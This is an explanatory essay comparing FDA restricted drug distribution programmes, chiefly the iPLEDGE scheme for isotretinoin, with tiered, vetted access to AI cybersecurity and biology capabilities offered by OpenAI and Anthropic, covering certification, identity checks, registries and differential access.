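# Prescriber Certification and Restricted Drug Distribution as a Model for Tiered AI Access

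## How restricted drugs are distributed and how AI access is tiered

Restricted drug distribution means supplying a medicine only through approved people and places, under set conditions. In the United States, this usually happens through a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety programme that the federal drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), can require for a risky drug and that the drug's manufacturer designs and runs. In the strictest programmes, doctors and pharmacies must be certified, patients go on a register, and the pharmacist dispenses each supply only after someone has recorded a required result, such as a negative pregnancy test.

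Tiered access to artificial intelligence is a newer practice that works in a similar way. A developer blocks some of a model's abilities for the public and makes more of them available to users it has vetted. Vetting may cover who the applicant is, whom they work for and what they plan to do. Developers do this because many of these abilities are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help an engineer repair them or a thief exploit them.

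### From the ordinary prescription to the REMS

An ordinary prescription already restricts access to a drug. A licensed clinician sees the patient and prescribes a drug, dose and quantity, and a licensed pharmacist checks the order and dispenses it. Their licences cover most of the drugs a pharmacy stocks, and neither professional needs the manufacturer's permission to prescribe or dispense a particular one. The manufacturer sells the drug to a wholesaler and normally never learns which patients take it. American clinicians write about a billion prescriptions a year, according to *REMS Logic Model* (Toyserkani, Robottom and Morrato, 2025), and nearly all of them are handled this way.

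For a small number of drugs, FDA decides that the ordinary route is not enough and requires a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). Congress gave it this power in 2007 (21 U.S.C. 355-1). In deciding, the agency must weigh how many people will take the drug and for how long, how serious their illness is, how much the drug helps, how bad its known or possible side effects are, and whether the molecule is new. It can impose a REMS when it approves the drug, or later if new safety information turns up.

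A REMS may consist only of a handout for patients, letters to doctors, or special packaging for a drug that people abuse. *Adaptation for Regulatory Application* (Toyserkani, Huynh and Morrato, 2020) reports that most early REMS only provided information. FDA has since ended most of those programmes. By 2019, 51 of 61 active programmes required doctors, pharmacists or patients to do something before or during treatment, and by January 2025 the figure was 69 of 73.

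These obligations carry the statutory name "elements to assure safe use". FDA may impose them only on a drug that works but has a specific serious risk, and only if the agency would otherwise refuse to approve the drug or would take it off the market. They therefore give the regulator a third answer besides yes and no. There are six of them, and FDA can require one or any combination:

1. Prescribers have particular training or experience, or hold a special certification for the drug.
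2. The pharmacies, practitioners or hospitals that dispense the drug hold a special certification.
3. Patients receive the drug only in certain settings. Lemtrada, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, is available only in hospitals and infusion centres, because the infusion itself can set off a life-threatening reaction.
4. Patients receive the drug only on evidence of safe-use conditions, such as a laboratory result.
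5. Each patient undergoes monitoring. The example in FDA's *What's in a REMS?* is a regular eye test for a drug that can damage vision.
6. Each patient joins a registry, which follows them during treatment and sometimes afterwards.

Congress also put limits on the elements. They must be proportionate to the risk, must not unduly burden patients' access (particularly for people in rural areas or with life-threatening illnesses), and must fit existing drug distribution systems as far as practicable. For the second, third and fourth elements, the manufacturer may have to build what the law calls an implementation system. FDA's *REMS Logic Model* (2024), a draft guidance for manufacturers, gives as examples a website or call centre for enrolment and a database of certified sites.

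According to FDA's *Roles of Different Participants in REMS*, FDA decides that a drug needs a programme, the manufacturer proposes one, and FDA approves it. The manufacturer must then carry it out and report on how well its own programme works, normally after eighteen months, after three years and in the seventh year.

### One prescription, from enrolment to release

Isotretinoin, a drug for severe acne first sold as Accutane, illustrates nearly all of this. It causes severe birth defects, and the risk is extremely high even if a patient takes it only briefly while pregnant. Its programme, iPLEDGE, covers every manufacturer's version of the drug and was the largest REMS when FDA staff wrote FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers. They counted more than 20,000 active prescribers, more than 50,000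 pharmacies and more than 300,000 new patients a year. The briefing describes the following procedure for a patient who can become pregnant.

Before prescribing isotretinoin, a doctor reads a prescriber guide and fills in an enrolment form, attesting that they understand the risks and will follow the rules. A year later they must read the guide and attest again. Some other programmes also require a knowledge test. At the pharmacy, a designated representative does much the same, then trains the staff and accepts audits. Wholesalers' contracts with the manufacturers allow them to ship isotretinoin only to certified pharmacies, so an uncertified pharmacy should have none to dispense, even to a customer with a prescription.

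At the first visit, the doctor records whether the patient can become pregnant, explains the risks, and completes an enrolment form, which they both sign and which is sent to iPLEDGE. A patient who can become pregnant takes a pregnancy test, then a second one at least 19 days later. Under the 2023 rules, the second test had to go through a certified laboratory. The patient must also use two forms of contraception or commit to abstinence.

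The doctor then records the counselling and the test result in the iPLEDGE system. The doctor and patient separately enter the patient's contraception. If their entries for the main method differ, the system will not authorise the prescription until they resolve the mismatch.

When the patient goes to the pharmacy, the pharmacist looks them up by identification number, as iPLEDGE (2022) instructs, and asks the system for permission to dispense. If every condition is on record, the system returns a risk management authorisation, a number specific to that prescription. The pharmacist cannot dispense the drug without this number, but does not have to read a laboratory report or phone the doctor, because the number confirms that the conditions are on record.

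The pharmacist may dispense at most 30 days' supply, with no refills, and the patient has to collect it within seven days of giving the sample for the pregnancy test. If the patient doesn't collect it, the pharmacist reverses the authorisation and puts the drug back in stock. A month later the patient needs a new test, a new entry from the doctor and a new number. The supply limit keeps spare tablets out of circulation and brings the patient back for these checks every month. If a patient becomes pregnant, a registry records the case so that the manufacturers can work out what went wrong.

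In February 2026, FDA approved changes, listed in its *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, that let doctors accept home pregnancy tests once treatment has begun and let a patient who misses the seven-day window take a new test at once. Doctors also no longer have to record counselling every month for patients who cannot become pregnant. FDA (2026) delayed the start of the new rules from August to 15 November 2026 to allow more time for testing the system. The program still requires a certified doctor, an enrolled patient and the pharmacist's authorisation.

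Manufacturers initially bear the cost of the database, website and call centre, which they run through a contractor. Doctors and pharmacies supply the staff time. Patients and their insurers pay for the drug, the visits and the tests, and a patient who misses a deadline may pay for some of those twice. Insurers often require their own approval as well, called prior authorisation. People easily confuse it with the safety check, but a patient can pass either one and fail the other. In Pharmacy Times' panel discussion *The Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS) Program*, one participant distinguishes the two, explaining that the manufacturer is responsible for the REMS, on FDA's orders, while prior authorisation is a matter between the patient and the insurer.

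Programmes for drugs with similar risks tend to become more alike. All manufacturers of lenalidomide, a cancer drug related to thalidomide, share one programme, and in April 2026 FDA approved changes that aligned it with the programmes for thalidomide and a third related drug. The approval letter also recommended that Bristol-Myers Squibb, which makes the original brand, submit its plans for audits and for handling participants who break the rules. The company is therefore largely responsible for enforcement too, and the agency reviews its plans.

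### Structured access

Unlike a drug, a trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run, change and copy the model. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own computers and let users send requests over the internet, which is called hosted access. Every hosted request passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can run a classifier there, which is a program that sorts requests or answers by risk. The developer can then block some, log others, or pass them to a weaker model. Developers create tiers by setting these controls differently for different groups of users.

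Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named the practice and gave a rationale for it. Structured access means building "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". This is meant to prevent the user from doing harm with the system, on purpose or by accident, and from getting round that restriction by modifying or rebuilding the system. What Shevlane calls use controls serve the first aim by determining who may use the system, for what, and with which abilities available. Controls on modification and reproduction serve the second, chiefly by keeping the weights and training code out of users' hands.

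Use controls can be built into the software or applied through the procedures around it. In Shevlane's example, a developer who does not want a language model to make diagnoses could strip medical text from its training data, or could leave the model alone, vet the users, and turn away anyone who wants it for diagnosis. Like prescriber certification, the second method restricts access without weakening the product for people who can be trusted with it.

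Shevlane treats a file of model weights as both information, which people can read and pass on, and a tool, which does work when it runs on the right computer. The proposal is to let people use the tool without giving them the information. A hosted service makes this possible, and it also lets the developer withdraw an ability from everyone overnight if it turns out to be dangerous. For these reasons, Shevlane considers hosting clearly better than building restrictions into copies that run on users' own machines.

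Examples already existed in 2022. OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, let approved users reach its GPT-3 language models through a website and a programming interface, and required outside developers to get approval for the applications they built. It did this partly for commercial reasons and partly because it worried about mass-produced disinformation. Google offered approved customers facial recognition that worked only on a set list of celebrities. Shevlane did not draw the idea from medicines, and the older parallel in the chapter is the laboratory that prints DNA to order and first screens the orders in case someone is trying to make a weapon.

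As of late 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that limit certain capabilities to users they have vetted, and governments have begun to restrict some models as well. Users usually have to verify their identity, state their purpose and have their activity logged.

### Matching the parts

People have compared AI with drugs for years, but they have mostly focused on how drugs are approved for sale rather than how restricted drugs are distributed. In 2023, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and prominent critic of the AI industry, asked Congress for something like an FDA for AI, an agency that would weigh risks and benefits before large-scale deployment. Several licensing proposals took the same approach. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the underlying model approval regulation, in which the regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the results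 to decide whether the firm may sell it. They find that attempts to apply the FDA model to AI have so far relied on "vague metaphors", which they consider understandable early in a debate but undesirable once real policies are being considered. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, a memo from a meeting of experts on drugs and on AI, calls the comparison a "blunt metaphor" and recommends examining particular FDA-style interventions one by one.

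Restricted distribution is one such intervention, and it has had much less attention. It also bears on a weakness the AI Now memo points out: FDA's power is greatest at approval and drops sharply once a product is on the market. With isotretinoin, FDA keeps some of that power after approval because access must be renewed every month. The table below pairs the six elements, and two supply-chain features that make them enforceable, with their nearest AI counterparts.

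| Drug element | AI counterpart | Job of both | First visible difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriber training or certification | Vetting of applicants by a developer or government | Keep the product with people who know the risk and have accepted rules | The prescriber already has a medical licence to lose; an AI applicant may hold no licence at all |
| Certified pharmacies | Hosted access on the provider's computers | Put a checkpoint between maker and user | The pharmacy is a separate business; the AI host is often the maker |
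| Limited settings, such as hospitals | Access for named organisations only, or only inside their secured systems | Confine use to places with the right staff and safeguards | An infusion stays in the room; a model's answer can leave as text |
| Evidence of safe-use conditions | An attestation, meaning a signed statement of identity or purpose | Establish before supply that the conditions hold | A laboratory can detect a pregnancy but not an intention |
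| Patient monitoring | Usage logs and their review | Notice trouble during use | Doctors watch the patient's body; providers watch the user's requests |
| Patient registry | A verified account, after a know-your-customer (KYC) check of the kind banks make | Tie each use to a known person and allow a look back | A registry follows the people at risk; an account record follows the user |
| Authorisation number for each supply | A classifier's decision on each request | Make access depend on a fresh check | One check a month on facts already entered, against a rapid guess about risk on every request |
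| Contracts with wholesalers | Security around the model weights | Stop supply through other channels | A stolen bottle runs out; stolen weights do not |

Vetting and certification are clearly similar, but the third row is a looser match. A hospital matters to a Lemtrada patient because it has nurses and equipment on hand if a reaction starts, while a company's secured network offers no such help to anyone the model's output might hurt. Two other differences apply to every row, and the table does not show them well.

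The drug system involves several people where the AI system may involve only one. A doctor decides that the patient should have isotretinoin, a pharmacist who works for neither of them dispenses it, and the patient takes it. The programme's strength comes partly from checking these people's records against each other, as when the system compares the doctor's entry on contraception with the patient's. By contrast, somebody who applies for a restricted AI model for their own use states the need, vouches for the purpose and then uses the product, so there is nobody else's entry to compare. The arrangement is closer to the medical one when an organisation such as a hospital or a bank is the deployer, meaning that it puts the model to use in its own work. A manager there can decide which employees need the restricted version and answer for them, but the manager is on the same payroll as the users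 and has no professional duty like a doctor's. Carpenter and Ezell observe that FDA's whole approach relies on the standards of the health professions, and AI has no ready equivalent.

The other difference is that drugs mostly endanger the people who take them, while AI misuse mostly endangers third parties. Congress wrote the REMS law with harm to users in mind. The serious harms it lists are death, a life-threatening event, hospitalization, lasting incapacity and birth defects, and all but birth defects happen to the person taking the drug. The law's references to overdose and abuse also concern harm to the user. AI misuse can harm the owner of a computer that someone breaks into with a model's help, or the public, if a model helps someone make a weapon. Carpenter and Ezell list risks that can spread from one person to others among the ways the FDA model fits AI badly. They add that biological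 medicines can carry such risks too, and that regulators can manage them because infectious disease specialists know many of the warning signs.

Isotretinoin is a better test case for AI access than most drugs because the injury falls on a fetus rather than the patient. But few patients want to conceive while taking it, so most have their own reason to comply with the checks. Even so, FDA staff noted reports in the medical literature of patients who falsified home pregnancy tests. AI users who plan to harm someone else lack that reason to comply, so one should expect them to cheat more often and more skilfully.

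Tiered AI access also leaves the people at risk out of the paperwork. AI Now's memo distinguishes an AI system's users, who obtain it, from its subjects, on whom they use it, and notes that the users are often more powerful. An isotretinoin patient signs a form, hears the warnings and goes on a register. Someone whose computer is broken into with the help of AI does none of this, and probably cannot tell which model the intruder used, or whether the intruder used one at all. By contrast, a prescriber who hears that a drug has injured a patient usually knows what the patient was taking.

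## Certifying prescribers and vetting AI users

A licensed doctor can prescribe isotretinoin after reading a guide and signing a form, without having to persuade anyone that they are trustworthy. AI developers ask applicants for far more proof of their identity, but they require very little evidence of knowledge.

### How a doctor becomes certified

Doctors who prescribe isotretinoin enrol, train and sign the agreement almost at once, with no prior interview or inspection of their practice. They read a guide that covers the birth defects, the acceptable forms of contraception and the monthly routine. On the enrolment form they declare that they know how severe the defects are and what makes an unplanned pregnancy more likely, and that they can counsel patients on contraception or will refer them to someone who can. They also promise to report any pregnancy they learn of.

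For some drugs the manufacturer adds a knowledge test, because a signature does not show that the doctor has absorbed the guide. Bristol-Myers Squibb did this for mavacamten (Camzyos), which FDA approved in 2022 for a disease that thickens the heart muscle. Mavacamten can weaken the heart enough to cause heart failure. Before prescribing it, a doctor must study the training material and pass an assessment on this danger, the ultrasound scans that detect it, and other medicines that make it worse. The doctor then submits the assessment with the enrolment form.

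Doctors who prescribe isotretinoin must renew their certification every year, because a permanent certification would show only that they had once read the required material. Between renewals, the manufacturers can deactivate anyone who breaks the rules, and FDA leaves individual cases to them. A deactivated doctor keeps their medical licence and can still prescribe other drugs.

Certification assumes that prescribers act in good faith. Manufacturers can reasonably assume this because a state board has already examined the doctor's education and can take the licence away, and because a doctor gains nothing by injuring a patient. They have in mind a busy, well-meaning prescriber who doesn't know about the second pregnancy test or forgets it.

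### OpenAI's programmes for cybersecurity and biology

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, together with a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could be honest or malicious. Restrictions meant to stop attackers had therefore hindered honest work, so OpenAI decided to consider who was asking. Researchers who needed a still more permissive model could express interest in an invite-only programme.

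In April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI aimed to expand the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. It also added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves and released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained to be more permissive about security work. Two days later, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI named 17 participating organisations, eight of them banks or investment firms. It had also given the new model to government evaluators in the United States and Britain.

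OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and runs it on two levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a repair holds. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks, such as penetration testing, in which a specialist breaks into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, pay for a plan and protect the account with a physical security key, a small device much harder to steal remotely than a password. The verification firm Persona then checks their identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID, know-your-customer checks and signals such as device health. OpenAI at first gave existing members until 1 September 2026 to get a hardware key, then moved the deadline to 1 October.

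An organisation applies by describing its security team and the work it wants to do. The contract terms appear in English in OpenAI's *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, the Albanian version of the request form from before the name change. The organisation warrants that everything on the form is true and promises to report material changes. It may give access only to its own staff. If someone uses its credentials in breach of the terms and a third party suffers loss, the organisation bears the cost, without the usual limit on liability. OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion and without a refund.

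Individuals can lose access for smaller reasons. A member who turns off the advanced security settings, or no longer has a qualifying key on the account, can lose approval and have to pass the identity check again. OpenAI warns that reapplying does not guarantee readmission and that its support staff cannot override or explain a failed verification. It has also removed some Blue members because of a technical fault in its verification process, then apologised and told them to reapply under the current rules.

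Approval also has limits. Members have to switch Daybreak on, or some models will answer under ordinary safeguards. Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but only Red approval does so on its successors, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol. Blue members therefore fall further behind the best tools as OpenAI releases stronger models, even if they do nothing wrong. OpenAI tells applicants in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse, and that they work alongside its other safeguards.

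OpenAI vets institutions that want access for biology research. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to act for the organisation, and the research must fit the organisation's mission. The required safeguards include channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats such as periodic access reviews, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorised access or misuse. Its staff may use OpenAI's general models for approved work such as vaccine development or genomics. As with cybersecurity, OpenAI can end the arrangement at its sole discretion.

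OpenAI requires a separate application for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for life sciences research. *Request access* lists three criteria: clear public benefit, strong governance, and security that limits the model to people with an approved need. OpenAI also checks a government ID. Under its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI gives selected institutions with service agreements a less restricted version of its services, because the standard safeguards hinder some useful research. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes OpenAI's offer of advanced models to vetted partners who build defences against biological threats. OpenAI's application pages for biology don't give the number of participants.

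### Anthropic's programmes

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing by giving about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Partners used it to scan their own code. By late May, they and Anthropic had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June, the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

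These organisations were all ones where an attack could do great damage. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Drug programmes do not select prescribers by how many people they could affect. A dermatologist with three isotretinoin patients signs the same form as one with three hundred, and the manufacturer has no reason to prefer either.

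Security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on less powerful models. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic replaced the programme's single level with three tiers and included the Mythos models in all three. The company explains in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the models it sells to everyone block most cyber work. The table compares Anthropic's tiers with OpenAI's.

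| Tier | Who may apply | Evidence | Work it opens up | Users and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Individuals: identity check, paid plan, hardware key. Organisations: details of the team and its planned work | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some general models | The organisation switches access on for chosen staff or projects |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval with stronger verification | Penetration testing and exploit development, on specialised cyber models as well | As for Blue; the GPT-6 Cyber model needs another approval |
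| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID, or business registration for organisations; a description of the work; attested account security | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | No default cap; target of two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Also proof of professional standing, background checks on staff and company-controlled devices | Penetration testing and exploit development | 75 users; target of two weeks, currently slower |
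| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Also authority to test critical systems, and a list of work that Red Team Access blocks | Testing power grids, flight systems and the like | 25 users; no target |

The requirements rise sharply at the tier where users may write exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) accepts different proof from different applicants. A testing firm can cite an accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without these must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates and supply a recent client reference or report. A company's own team of testers must show that the company runs a proper security programme, for instance through a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that is at least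 12 months old. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. For Specialized Access, it reviews each organisation together with the US government.

If an organisation applies for a higher tier than it qualifies for, Anthropic grants any lower tier it does qualify for while considering the rest of the request. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days. Even in the highest tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it can remove an organisation that sells a service built on the programme without separate approval. An organisation that adds too many people to the Red Team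 or Specialized tier through Anthropic's developer console loses access to the programme in every workspace until it is back under the cap. From 15 December 2026, members with Defense Access will need phishing-resistant login methods and will no longer be able to use API keys, the long-lasting passwords that let one program call another.

Anthropic publishes caps for these tiers but not totals. Glasswing has roughly 200 partners, whereas more than 20,000 doctors actively prescribed isotretinoin in 2023. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. At two weeks per application and with a backlog already, the process is slow for that many users.

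Approval in cybersecurity does not carry over to biology, where Anthropic's safeguards stay in place at every tier. Anthropic runs a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for eligible organisations in that field. Vetting is simpler for its discounted team plan for scientists. Once Anthropic has verified the head of an academic or nonprofit lab, that person can add the lab's other researchers. The plan makes ordinary use cheaper, so little is at stake if a lab head adds the wrong person.

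### Knowing the risk and being trusted with it

None of these programmes includes a lesson or an exam comparable to the one for mavacamten. The closest is Anthropic's interest in certificates such as the OSCP, which testers earn by breaking into practice systems. The OSCP proves that its holder can attack systems, but not that they know how AI models go wrong or what to do when one finds two hundred flaws in someone else's software.

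The lack of training probably does little harm with professional penetration testers, who learned about permission and disclosure long before applying. The case for training is stronger at the widest tier. Anthropic advises organisations to give Defense Access to the rest of the security team and to developers and other employees whose work touches on security. On its Team plan, every user gets access automatically. One administrator applies and passes the identity check, and many of the colleagues who then use the models have been vetted only by their employer. An isotretinoin pharmacy also enrols through one representative, but that person has to train the staff.

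AI developers could put the same duty on the administrator. A short course might cover how to keep automated tests within the systems their owner has agreed to include, how to store a working exploit, how to report a flaw to the people who maintain the software, and whom to call if an account is stolen. Reporting seems an especially good subject, because Anthropic found after the first weeks of Glasswing that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and repair flaws, rather than on finding them. Training would not stop an attacker, who would study and pass. It would also waste experts' time, and compulsory courses put people off, which was a common complaint about the waiver American doctors once needed to prescribe buprenorphine for opioid addiction. These are good reasons to leave training out of the red-team tiers, but weaker reasons to leave it out of a tier with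 no cap on users.

The drug programmes also oversee participants better after admission. The AI developers tie access to some account settings. OpenAI can withdraw an individual's approval if the account no longer has a qualifying key, and Anthropic's developer console keeps a workspace inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. For other controls, such as background checks, Anthropic relies on the organisation's attestation. But a person may keep a secure account after leaving the job that justified access, and OpenAI relies on organisations to report such changes. Neither company's guidance to applicants sets a date by which approved members must justify their access again.

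AI access programmes may commonly specify who is eligible but report little about what happens afterwards. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give researchers access to AI, including Anthropic's for life sciences. Nine stated who was eligible, but six did not state how long access lasted, and seven reported no measure of use or results. Under a REMS, by contrast, the manufacturer must report to FDA on a fixed schedule on how well the programme works. Most of the ten AI programmes hand out credits, seats or computing time rather than restricted abilities, so the pattern may not hold for cybersecurity, where OpenAI's contract states plainly who pays when something goes wrong.

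The drug system is also a useful model for handling removals. In both fields a company decides whom to expel, but FDA can ask to see a drug company's plan for handling people who break the rules. Nobody has a comparable role when OpenAI turns down a security researcher. Members whom OpenAI removed by mistake had to apply again, like anyone else.

Drug programmes could also borrow from AI vetting. Where experience matters more than reading the training material, they could ask prescribers for evidence that a third party can confirm. Congress already allows FDA to require particular experience of prescribers, and a record of supervised treatment would show it better than a signature. Stronger logins, such as hardware keys, would also make it harder for someone to break into an isotretinoin prescriber's account and enter a pregnancy test that never took place. Background checks would add much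 less, because a licensing board already oversees every prescriber.

Tiers would be less clearly useful in prescriber certification. They could perhaps let a dermatologist who prescribes isotretinoin every day skip the yearly reading that an occasional prescriber needs, but the reading takes little time compared with the monthly entries for each patient, and a second class of prescriber would add paperwork.

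### Differential access

Both companies justify their tiers by saying that defenders should get strong tools before attackers do. This approach is called differential access, a term Ee, Kraprayoon and their colleagues coined in a May 2025 report. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) explain that "differential" refers to the gap between attackers and defenders, which the approach aims to make as wide as possible. A developer can therefore fail either by letting attackers in or by leaving defenders without help. Drug certification involves no such contest, since no one is competing with certified prescribers to give patients isotretinoin without a pregnancy test.

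The 2025 framework offers developers three strategies, in order of increasing restriction:

1. Promote access. The developer encourages wide use, which suits abilities that carry little risk.
2. Manage access. The developer sets conditions on who may use an ability and how.
3. Deny by default. The developer withholds the ability from nearly everyone.

Defenders get priority under all three strategies. Even a developer that denies access by default should give some defenders access, so that they can prepare for when adversaries have something similar. To choose a strategy, the developer considers how dangerous the model's cyber abilities are, then ranks defenders by maturity and role. Maturity is roughly how well an organisation can handle such a tool, and role is what it protects or whom it serves. The framework includes four example schemes that combine these factors.

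The programmes of 2026 fit this scheme fairly well. Ordinary code review on public models is promoted access, and Daybreak Blue and Anthropic's Defense Access are managed access. Glasswing in its first months came close to denial by default with exceptions for defenders. The 2025 report had also suggested early work with organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which became Glasswing partners. OpenAI also considers an applicant's role by weighing how much the applicant could strengthen security for everyone else.

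Organisations that score well on maturity often differ from those that score well on role. A large cloud company scores well on both. A small water utility has a vital role but may have no staff who could use a vulnerability scanner. A developer that gives more weight to maturity will deny the utility access, while one that gives more weight to role may provide a tool the utility can't use.

Ee and Kraprayoon's 2026 article on this problem amounts to a criticism of how developers have applied the pair's own idea. They argue that restricting a strong model gives defenders some time, but not much. Open-weight models have tended to trail the best ones by about eight months, and in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months. Restriction also delays useful products and makes developers' claims about their models hard for outsiders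 to verify. Whether restriction is worthwhile depends on what defenders do with the time, and hospitals, utilities and port authorities lack the staff and money to do much.

Ee and Kraprayoon's remedy has three parts. First, governments and developers would decide whom to help first, based on either how many customers an organization already serves (security firms and cloud providers) or how serious a failure would be (water, energy, transport and communications). Next, engineers would adapt a general model into a tool for a particular setting and test it on a simulated copy of the control system before anyone connects it to a real one. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on tools of this sort for hospitals. Finally, they suggest that governments pay for engineers to work alongside the operators and install the tools.

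They argue mostly by analogy with the Covid-19 pandemic, in which lockdowns helped only countries that used the time to vaccinate, and they do not measure how much a weak defender gains from access alone. Anthropic's later experience gives them some support. When it launched a wider effort in October, Anthropic (2026) wrote about Glasswing that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", although its partners had found many flaws. The new effort sends engineers to work on site with defenders of power, water and transport systems, and offers free security scans to open-source projects. Anthropic's partners were among the strongest defenders anywhere, so if they could not repair flaws as fast as they found them, a hospital with two IT staff will do worse.

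Training a hospital's own staff could take years, as Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge, while the head start may last only months. That favours giving priority to organisations that can help many others. A utility without security staff is like the patient, who doesn't need to understand the drug because a certified doctor does. A security firm that serves many small customers could act as the doctor. Anthropic accepts applications from such firms, on condition that their own staff run the model and the customer receives only finished work those staff have reviewed.

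## Patient registries and identity checks

Certification covers the doctors and pharmacies that supply a drug, while a patient registry covers the people who take it. The registry blocks supply to anyone who has not enrolled, links each supply to a particular person, and collects outcomes so that the manufacturer and the regulator can learn what happened to patients. A know-your-customer (KYC) check on an AI user links use to a particular person fairly well, but it blocks less than a drug registry does and collects no outcomes.

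### Why isotretinoin needed a registry

For more than twenty years, FDA and the maker of isotretinoin tried to prevent pregnancies exposed to the drug without registering patients. They began in 1982 with a warning on the label and letters to doctors. In 1988 the manufacturer added education, reminders and consent forms. In 2000, FDA's advisers heard that 36% of female patients of childbearing age still had no pregnancy test before starting treatment. The advisers recommended registering every patient and linking each prescription to a test.

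The manufacturer first tried yellow stickers, starting in October 2001. Doctors put one on each prescription to show the pharmacist that the counselling and tests had taken place. Well over 90% of prescriptions carried a sticker, but about 9% of the women who received one reported not having had a pregnancy test. Pharmacists could not tell those prescriptions from the others. In 2004 the advisers again called for registration, and iPLEDGE fully replaced the stickers in March 2006.

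Doctors, pharmacies, wholesalers and all patients, male and female, now had to register in a single database. Thalidomide and the schizophrenia drug clozapine already had strict programmes, according to *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?*, but doctors prescribed neither as widely as isotretinoin. Because the manufacturers share the database, a patient refused by the system cannot get the drug by asking for another brand. For the same reason, every brand became hard to get when the database failed in December 2021. The FDA also requires each authorisation to verify that the patient is enrolled, which ties every supply to a particular person.

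Enrolment alone keeps few people out, since any patient with a certified doctor can enrol. The registry blocks supply mainly by requiring a negative pregnancy test on the patient's record. According to the *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023) from IPMG, the manufacturers' joint group, at least 516 patients in the first sixteen years tested negative, waited 30 days, and then tested positive before receiving any isotretinoin. The group has an interest in showing that its programme works, but a positive test before the first capsule is hard to misinterpret. The prescribing information had recommended two tests since 2000, and a careful doctor could have ordered the second without a registry, but the registry made it much harder to skip.

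### Did fewer pregnancies end in exposure?

*The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure* (Shin, Cheetham and colleagues, 2011) is the best comparison of iPLEDGE with the stickers. It covers all 8,344 patients at Kaiser Permanente, a large health system in California, who could become pregnant and who filled an isotretinoin prescription between March 2004 and February 2008, the two years before and the two years after iPLEDGE replaced the stickers. Chart review confirmed 29 fetal exposures in 9,912 courses of treatment. The rate fell from 3.11 to 2.67 per 1,000 courses, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.69). The estimated change in risk was a 24% fall, but the data were compatible with anything from a 64% fall to a 61% rise. At least one later article, *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy*, wrongly reports this result as a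 significant decrease.

A year earlier, Shin, Niu and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of the iPLEDGE Program on Isotretinoin Fetal Exposure*, analysed only the Southern California patients. They reported that the risk fell by 55% among patients under 21 and rose by 46% among older ones. That difference is weak evidence at most, because it rests on 14 exposures in all and the published margins of error are narrower than 14 events would normally allow.

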